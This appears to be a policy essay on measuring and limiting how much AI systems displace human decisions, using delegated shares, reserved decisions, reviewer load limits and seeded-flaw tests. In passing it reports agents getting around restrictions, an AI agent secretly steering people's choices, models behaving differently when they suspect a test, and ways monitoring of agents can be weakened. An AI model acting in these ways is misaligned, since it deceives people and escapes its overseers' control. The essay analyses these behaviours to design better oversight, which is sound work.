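There is no sign that SKAI has changed an outcome. It took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) quotes a managing director of the fund as saying that SKAI, like the other members, voted in favour on practically every question.

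It is also unclear who controls SKAI's vote. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that people must upload SKAI's documents, configure its participation or sign its absentee ballots. Sixteen of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were absentee votes. The extra seat may therefore shift influence from the other directors to whoever operates the system.

Under Kazakh company law, only a natural person may be a director. In January 2026 the Russian news agency TASS reported that the country's financial regulator had confirmed this applies to all joint-stock companies, including state-owned ones. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a later list of members, still includes the AI system SKAI.

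### When separate decisions compete

AI votes on a committee dilute human votes because they all bear on the same question. Most added decisions bear on different questions, so they don't have this effect. If software reprices milk a thousand times, a manager still has as much say as before over whether to stock a new brand of bread.

An average over all decisions can fall even when people still decide everything they decided before. Suppose ten committees of people each decide one question, and software then starts deciding 90 other questions alone. The proportion of questions that people can settle without AI falls from 100% to 10%, although the ten committees work exactly as before. Moon and Boudreaux's measures avoid the growing denominator only if they follow the same decisions over time.

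Separate decisions compete when they need the same limited resource. Suppose a laboratory can run 50 experiments a week, and its researchers propose 40, all of which go ahead. AI agents then propose another 160, and the laboratory picks 50 of the 200 at random. The researchers still propose 40 a week, but on average only ten now go ahead, so their proposals have lost three-quarters of their effect. If the laboratory could run all 200, the researchers would lose nothing, but the agents' share of proposals would still be 80%.

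Attention is limited too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human culture could flourish more than ever while becoming marginal. The paper compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and share it more widely, but their cultures remain relatively marginal within modern states.

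Added decisions in one field can also compete with human influence in another, because economic power can influence politics and culture. For example, the owner of a trading program could spend its profits on lobbying. That makes it hard to be sure that any profitable use of AI leaves human influence in other fields unchanged. But the money the program adds to the lobbying budget depends on how much it earns rather than how many trades it makes.

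### Choosing the options

An AI that controls the options can influence a decision without having a vote or a share of the budget. Suppose the five-person committee must choose between A, B and C. Two members rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. In votes between two options, A beats B by 3–2, B beats C by 4–1, and C beats A by 3–2.

Software that passes only two options to the committee can choose the winner by leaving one out. A wins if C is left out, B wins if A is left out, and C wins if B is left out. People cast every vote, so the delegated share of votes is zero. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded.

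Screening can also widen people's choice. A hiring committee that used to consider ten people it already knew might have software search 1,000 applications and suggest 20. Most of those 1,000 assessments are added decisions. The software could find good candidates the committee would never have met, or reject such candidates before the committee sees them. Members' ability to look through the rejected applications is a better indicator of their influence than the software's share of the assessments.

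### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence institutions both through their decisions, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI takes over the work people do for them, institutions will have less reason to keep people satisfied.

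Most of this argument concerns displacement, but people can also lose bargaining power when AI adds to what they do without replacing it. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on workers. New AI-run companies then add $300 billion a year in tax revenue without putting anyone out of work. Workers still pay $60 billion, but that is now 15% of revenue instead of 60%. The government could survive a tax strike much more easily, so it has less reason to listen to them.

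Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which depend more on outside income such as oil revenue than on taxing their citizens. These governments can use the money to keep the army and social elites loyal. The comparison shows a possible mechanism but doesn't settle what AI revenue would do, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

Their account distinguishes absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from the milder relative disempowerment, in which people keep considerable wealth, and may even get richer, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. Growth could hide this change. The number of decisions people make might never fall under relative disempowerment, which is a good reason to look at their share of all decisions as well as the total they make.

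People's bargaining power depends on how well an institution could manage if they withdrew, not on their share of its activity. Ten technicians who do only 1% of a factory's work can stop it by striking if it can't run without them. But if AI could replace them overnight, they would have little leverage even while they did all the work. By mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code, but a staff walkout would presumably still have stopped most of the work, because none of the company's research was fully autonomous.

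The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress. If progress stalled while institutions still needed people for essential tasks, those people would keep their leverage no matter how many decisions software added.

Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless recommend tracking something close to a delegated share: the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes. Counting only major decisions would leave out most of the prices and schedule updates that inflate the total, although someone would have to define "major". They also suggest tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending. Their paper and the forum post on measurement both leave open how to tell beneficial help from a harmful loss of human influence.

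People may also come to depend on decisions they never made themselves. Boudreaux says people might be unable to take back control because they had lost the skills to do so, or because removing AI would be too costly and complex. Nobody revised batteries' offers by hand 49 million times a year, so traders have no such skill to lose. But if investors build more batteries because software can manage them, switching the software off becomes more expensive every year.

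### How the cases differ

These arguments apply unevenly to pricing, moderation, scheduling and research:

| Case | Does software replace a human rule? | How could its decisions weaken people's? | Do institutions need people less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualized pricing | Yes, if the staff's list price no longer limits what shoppers pay | Rarely, since one shopper's price doesn't outvote another's | Hardly, since shops still need customers |
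| Content moderation | Rarely, for posts that nobody would have reported | By controlling which posts people see | Partly, since platforms need fewer moderators but still need users |
| Scheduling | Yes, if software can move shifts after a manager has set them | By taking up time that workers could have planned for themselves | Hardly, while people still do the scheduled work |
| Research at AI companies | Rarely, for experiments that nobody would have run | By using computing power and reviewers' time | Potentially a great deal, if agents stop needing human direction |

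Australia's electricity market shows why competition alone doesn't make the share informative. Batteries run by software compete with human traders for the same sales, but each revised offer replaces the last. A battery that rebids 500 times a day still has only one current offer for each service and interval. Human traders compete against the power in that offer, and rebidding more often doesn't add to it.

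### When a rising share means lost influence

The delegated share can measure a loss of human influence, even when software has displaced no human decisions, if human and machine decisions affect the same outcome and carry similar weight. Committee votes meet this condition, as do proposals for a laboratory's 50 places if only those proposals are counted. An 80% share of all the laboratory's decisions, including thermostat settings, would be a poor measure of who directs the research.

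Machines' decisions take influence from people only if they also differ from those people would have made. If agents propose the experiments researchers would have chosen, the researchers get the results they wanted with less effort. If the agents pursue other questions, or nobody can tell what they are pursuing, the same 80% means people have lost much of their control over the research.

A share of revenue or essential labour is a more useful measure of bargaining power than a share of decisions, but only if the institution could manage without what people contribute. The confirmations in the rota example meet none of these conditions, because they raise the delegated share without changing any shifts.

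## Limits that still work when the total grows

A regulator who expects machines to add decisions can calculate the share differently, using weights, fixed lists or counts of policies. The regulator can instead set limits that don't need a share, such as a minimum amount of human deciding or a maximum workload for each reviewer.

### Weighting decisions by what is at stake

A weighted share weights each decision by its stakes, money or human time instead of counting all decisions equally. This stops thousands of trivial decisions from outweighing a few important ones. In the wholesaler example, weighting by money lowered the software's share from 99% to 50%.

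The result depends heavily on how decisions are weighted. Suppose a bank's software makes 9,900 changes to credit card limits in a month, worth $100 each, while staff decide on 100 mortgages of $300,000 each. A person would need two minutes for a limit change and five hours for a mortgage.

| Weight | Software | Staff | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 decisions | 100 decisions | 99% |
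| Money | $990,000 | $30 million | 3% |
| Time a person would need | 330 hours | 500 hours | 40% |

The bank would breach a 50% cap only if every decision counted equally. If it could choose the weights, it would weight each decision by the money involved. A regulator could set the weights instead, but a wrongly removed post has no market price, and an organization's own accounts can leave out costs that fall on other people, as they did with Robodebt.

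Weighting decisions by money does prevent one way of inflating the human total. Splitting a $300,000 mortgage decision into three approvals doesn't raise the total, provided the $300,000 is divided among them.

In ZipRecruiter's second experiment, the model set 47% of the quoted prices, or 55% when prices are weighted by revenue. Neither figure reflects the $499 ceiling, which did most to protect customers. In Australia's electricity market, weighting decisions by the revenue from the final offer would work better. A battery that rebid 500 times a day would then count the same as one that earned as much with five rebids. If each rebid were weighted by the full value of the power on offer, the first battery would count 100 times as much as the second.

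*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the percentage of AI companies' research and development spending that goes on computing power, and suggests that a rise could signal automation. But total spending can grow too. A company that spends $900 million on computing and $100 million on staff is at 90%. If it doubles its computing spending and keeps all its staff, it reaches about 95%.

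### Following a fixed list of decisions

A fixed basket is a list of decisions drawn up in a base year. An inspector tracks who makes those decisions in later years. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, machines made 100 at the start, took over 150 and added 250, which raised the delegated share to 40%. On a list of the original 1,000, the share would rise from 10% to 25%, so the inspector could see that machines had taken over 150 decisions from people. The list leaves out the 250 added decisions.

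Statistical offices face a similar choice when they measure inflation. They can compare the cost of last year's purchases at last year's and this year's prices, or make the same comparison for this year's purchases. Last year's purchases leave out new goods, while this year's include things people buy only because they have become cheap.

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the example of an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who used to buy almost no gold seems to gain almost nothing if we measure the gain with the basket of goods they bought before the invention. If they now spend 1% of their income on gold, the same gold would have cost their entire income at the old price, so the basket they buy now suggests that the invention roughly doubled what they can afford. The real gain is probably much smaller, because they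 could have used steel or bronze instead.

In May 2026 METR applied this reasoning to the productivity gain from AI, which it calls uplift. Old tasks are what someone would do in a day without AI, and new tasks are what they choose to do once they have it. For each set, METR divides the time the tasks take without AI by the time they take with it. Under certain assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

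In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours changing code. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now makes eight changes a day instead of four and still writes four documents.

With AI, the old day's work would take six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of everything. Any other mix they choose should be worth at least as much, which makes the lower limit a gain of 33%. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in eight. They chose the old mix instead, which should have been worth at least as much. The new work is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old, which makes the upper limit a gain of 50%.

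The gap between the limits grows as AI gets faster. The table assumes that value is the square root of documents times code changes. In the second row, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Speed-up on code | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 5 times | 67% | 124% | 200% |

The argument assumes that people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) also assumes that AI doesn't slow down any task and that doubling every output doubles the total value. METR accepts that the order could reverse in practice, because people misjudge AI's speed and sometimes use it to learn.

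The new-task figure can be far too high for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors started building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, but he hadn't built any, which suggests they weren't worth much to him.

A delegated share that counts every decision has the same weakness as the new-task measure, while a share calculated from a fixed basket of decisions resembles the old-task measure. If only machines add decisions, the fixed-basket share can never be higher than the full-count share, because (A + D)/T ≤ (A + D + N)/(T + N). This requires no assumption about how people spend their time, but neither share measures value or influence.

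At Anthropic, a list of the kinds of code that people wrote in 2024 would help show whether people still write them, which Claude's 90% share can't show. For Robodebt, a list of the 20,000 yearly reviews would have shown the software taking them over in 2016, but it would have left out the other 763,000 planned interventions, which did most of the harm.

An organization can also keep people in charge of a listed decision that no longer matters. If a shop's manager still sets a list price that no shopper pays, the basket shows no displacement. This would be harder to do if the basket listed outcomes, such as what shoppers pay for cereal.

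Broad categories can hide changes too. Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They used a fixed list of occupational tasks, found regular use of Claude in about 11% of them, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time needed for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks 17% is probably too high, because within each category people may choose the work that Claude speeds up most. A basket with a single entry for "writing reports" would miss a similar shift in who decides what.

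Any list becomes less relevant as an organization changes. A regulator could replace it every few years and publish results from both the old and new lists for one year, so that nobody mistakes a change in the list for a change in who decides.

### Counting policies instead of cases

A regulator could count each pricing policy, scoring model or moderation threshold once, however many cases it covers. The total would then grow only when an organization adopted new policies. Robodebt's averaging method would count once, and so would each of Instacart's price lists.

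The number of policies is easy to manipulate, because a company can put a hundred rules into one document. It also doesn't show how many people a policy affects. A public list of policies would be more useful than a count, especially if it gave the number of cases each policy covers. In 2015 an entry for Robodebt could have read "averages annual income, 866,857 planned reviews".

Policy counts also don't settle whether a score is a decision or only information for the person who decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but wouldn't disclose what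 information it used or how it weighted it. It argued that its customers, such as the lender, made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The German court had also warned of a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't have the details. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency now has to comply, not just the lender.

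Suppose an agency scores 100,000 applicants, and employees at ten banks sign every acceptance or refusal. If only the signatures count as decisions, people make all of them. If the banks follow the scores almost every time, the scores are automated decisions under the ruling. The delegated share is then 50% if each signature also counts as a human decision, and 100% if signing only carries out the automated decision.

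Under this approach, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how each lender uses it. If one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and another refuses half, the same score could be a decision at the first bank and only information at the second. The court's test has no set percentage, but an auditor can at least compare scores with outcomes, which is easier than finding out how carefully an employee thought before signing.

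### A minimum amount of human deciding

A human floor sets a minimum number of human decisions, regardless of how many decisions machines make. If an organization must keep at least 900 human decisions, machines can add 500 or a million more without breaching the rule, but replacing even one of the 900 would breach it.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a version of this for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. They would set a minimum human presence in the coalitions that can settle a question, depending on how much legitimacy the decision needs and how easily it can be reversed.

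In the earlier committee of five people and six AIs, the six AIs could pass a proposal alone. Suppose a new rule requires at least three of the five people to support any proposal. The AIs could then no longer pass anything alone, even if the committee added six more. But the rule gives the people only a veto, because all five together still need an AI's vote to pass a proposal. If the committee wanted the people to be able to pass proposals without the AIs, it would need to let a majority of the people decide by themselves.

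TikTok's figures show that a floor on the number of human decisions can detect displacement even when the total is huge. In the second quarter of 2025, 25.6 million removals were not credited to automation. If a regulator had counted those removals as human decisions and set the floor at that number, the fall to 6.0 million by early 2026 would have breached it, however many videos users uploaded. But the floor would also have required moderators to keep removing distressing videos that software could handle.

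By the earlier rough estimate, human bids in the electricity market rose from 3.1 million in 2020 to 7.7 million in 2025, so a floor on human bids at the 2020 level would have allowed all the rebids that batteries added.

A floor based on a count encourages organizations to give people easy cases. A floor based on votes can fail if AI chooses the options or recommends one persuasively. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before asking an AI model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it offers. A committee could do the same by recording its members' views before they see the AI's recommendation.

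### Decisions that only people may make

Article 22 of the EU's data-protection law generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is contract or consent, the person must still be able to get human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

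The article describes this as a right, but under the SCHUFA judgment it is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. In March 2026 EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected to a European Commission proposal that would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft by member states left the change out, though the final law may differ.

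If Article 22 had applied to Robodebt's online system, debt notices would probably have counted as significant decisions. The exception for decisions authorized by law should not have helped DHS, since the scheme was unlawful. But the article would not have covered the year when employees did the averaging. Individual grocery prices would probably fall outside it in most cases, because a few cents on cereal matters much less than being refused a loan. An online grocer could therefore add millions of prices without triggering the article, including ones shoppers consider unfair.

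Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies reserve certain decisions for humans, such as approving a costly training run, deploying a model, weakening the monitoring of agents or retiring a model. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions but has not specified which. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway, because agents with strong hacking skills have already got around other restrictions.

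A list of decisions reserved for humans leaves everything else to machines, which is a weakness when machines keep making new kinds of decision. Chan and colleagues propose that companies also record which actions AI may take and how much human approval each one needs. If a company treated that record as a complete list of permissions, agents would need approval for any new kind of action. This is safer when nobody can predict what the new actions will be, but it allows fewer useful ones than a reserved list does.

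Both kinds of list depend on honest labeling. A company could call a new model an update to avoid the approval that a deployment requires.

### A maximum load for each reviewer

Oversight capacity is the number of machine decisions that the available reviewers can properly examine in a given time. A load limit requires an organization to keep the number of decisions needing review within that capacity.

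Ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on half-hour cases can review 600 cases a week. If one machine decision in 1,000 needs review, the organization can run 600,000 machine decisions a week. To double that, it must hire ten more reviewers or make its software reliable enough that only one decision in 2,000 needs review. Unlike a 50% cap on the machine share of decisions, this limit doesn't require a human decision for each machine one.

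Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight an organization needs and the oversight it achieves. AI can narrow the gap by freeing staff from routine work or by producing detailed logs. AI can also widen the gap by making more errors, producing more work to check or leaving people with less hands-on knowledge. Saving staff time doesn't guarantee more oversight, because a company can use that time to develop products faster.

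It is difficult to decide how much one person can handle. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) compares this with a manager's span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. The paper describes it as crucial to find out how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. It gives no number, because the answer varies with the field and the purpose, and critical tasks need closer supervision at a higher cost.

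AI companies have published little evidence on how quickly their reviewers get worse as volume rises. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the human step of its transcript reviews and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. They warn that high volumes force reviewers either to approve work without proper scrutiny or to hand the review to more AI. That seems likely, but a regulator still wouldn't know whether to set the limit at 50 cases a day or 500.

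An invented example shows why the number matters. Suppose one case in 50 contains a serious error. A reviewer who checks 100 cases a day catches 90% of the errors, and one who rushes through 300 catches 25%.

| Cases reviewed per day | Errors in them | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The second reviewer examines three times as many cases but catches fewer errors. A rule that required only a high review rate would favour that reviewer.

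Waiting times can also show that a team is overloaded. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Measuring only how quickly the review began would miss most of that delay.

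Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, but this rate is harder to interpret. A fall from 10% to 2% could mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking them.

A load limit would have been a serious obstacle to Robodebt. Even if only one in ten planned interventions had needed a proper check, employees would have had to examine 78,300 files, almost four times their old yearly total. At TikTok, a minimum time per appeal would stop moderators from rushing, but it wouldn't require them to examine billions of harmless videos.

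An organization could evade the limit by deciding that fewer cases need review. Anthropic's software flags far more transcripts than people read, and raising the threshold for flagging would shorten the queue without making the agents safer. An outside body would therefore have to check some cases the software did not flag.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A seeded-flaw test measures how often planted errors get past an organization's checks. If a tester plants 100 errors and 15 get through, the miss rate is 15%. The denominator stays at 100 however much the agents do, but extra activity can still raise the miss rate if reviewers become too busy to catch as many errors.

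Pistillo and colleagues point to two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration adds images of fake weapons to airport X-ray screens to see how often staff spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows, or face sanctions. Apollo Research has run similar tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review the monitors' flags.

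The automated and human stages need separate tests. If a monitor catches 99 of 100 planted errors, the overall result looks excellent even if nobody reads the monitor's reports. A tester could put flawed cases directly into the human queue and count how many the reviewers catch. For reserved decisions, Pistillo and colleagues propose giving managers flawed AI proposals and measuring how many they override.

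One planted case, such as an invented person who correctly claimed benefits for half the year and then worked full-time, could have exposed Robodebt's central fault. In content moderation, a tester could upload harmful and harmless posts to measure wrongful removals as well as harmful posts that stay up, which the EU's database does not record.

These tests find only the kinds of error that somebody thinks to plant. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that the tests probably overstate real performance, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Chan and colleagues note that telling an AI to sabotage research in a controlled setting doesn't show whether it would try to do so unprompted.

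Small tests are also imprecise. If 15 of 100 planted errors get through, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 23%. A company could improve its score by planting obvious errors, so an independent tester should choose the errors and keep their timing secret.

### Limiting the volume or charging for each decision

A volume limit allows a fixed number of decisions in a period, while a charge makes every decision cost more. Under either rule, having people make more decisions doesn't entitle an organization to more machine decisions.

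In the wholesaler example, software made it worthwhile to decide all 11,110 orders individually, at ten cents each. A charge of 90 cents per software decision would raise that cost to $1, and the wholesaler would go back to its standing order for the 10,000 smallest. It would lose only $500 a year, because each forecast for those orders was worth 15 cents and cost ten.

The same charge would do little to keep people deciding the 110 large orders. A person's decision costs $10, and software would still cost $9 less per order. Removing the incentive to displace people would take a charge of at least $9.90, which would make every small decision unprofitable. As a flat charge rises, it therefore discourages added decisions well before it discourages displacement.

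A charge works best when an added decision burdens someone else. Pay for late schedule changes, for example, compensates the worker whose shift moves. If DHS had owed each Robodebt recipient $25 for the time spent answering a letter, its planned 783,000 interventions would have cost almost $20 million, compared with $500,000 for 20,000 reviews.

In the electricity market, a charge per rebid could also discourage battery owners from telling the operator how much power their batteries can supply. Canada's charge on stock-exchange messages reduced traffic but appears to have made trading more expensive. A limit or charge also encourages organizations to combine several decisions into one. A battery owner that paid for each rebid could wait and change 100 prices at once.

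### The case for keeping a plain share

The plain share has some practical advantages over these alternatives. It needs no weights, base year or list of important decisions, so anyone with the two counts can calculate it. A company can argue that a regulator has overvalued one decision or left another off a list, but it would have a harder time explaining away a rise from 10% to 90% if the unit being counted had stayed the same.

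A plain share can also reveal gradual changes that narrower rules, such as a reserved list, miss. Boudreaux warns that each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but that millions of them could add up until "no human is really deciding anything". A share measured across a whole organization would show this even if none of the decisions was important enough to be on the list.

A stable total helps when comparing figures within one company, as it did with TikTok's removals. Comparing companies is harder because they must also count the same things in the same way.

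Publishing the human and machine counts with the share would show whether people were making fewer decisions, although extra signatures could still inflate the human count. A regulator could then treat the share as a warning sign without capping it.

The table compares the plain share with the alternatives.

| Measure | Does it detect displacement? | Does it detect overload? | Does it permit useful added decisions? | Can outsiders audit it? |
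|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the plain share | Only if the total is stable | No | Only up to the cap | Yes, if the unit is fixed |
| Cap on a weighted share | Partly | No | Mostly, if their stakes are small | Only if the weights are fixed and public |
| Fixed basket | Yes, for listed decisions | No | Yes | Yes, until the list is out of date |
| Count of policies | Rarely | No | Yes | Partly, since companies can combine policies |
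| Human floor | Yes, once human decisions fall below it | No | Yes | The number, but not the quality |
| Reserved decisions | Yes, for listed decisions | No | Yes, outside the list | Who signed, but not how carefully |
| Maximum load per reviewer | No | Yes | Yes, with enough reviewers | Yes, if outsiders also check unflagged cases |
| Seeded-flaw test | No | Yes, if it tests people separately | Yes | Yes, if outsiders plant the errors |
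| Volume limit or charge | No | No, though it may prevent it | Only within the limit or if they are worth the charge | Yes, if the unit is fixed |
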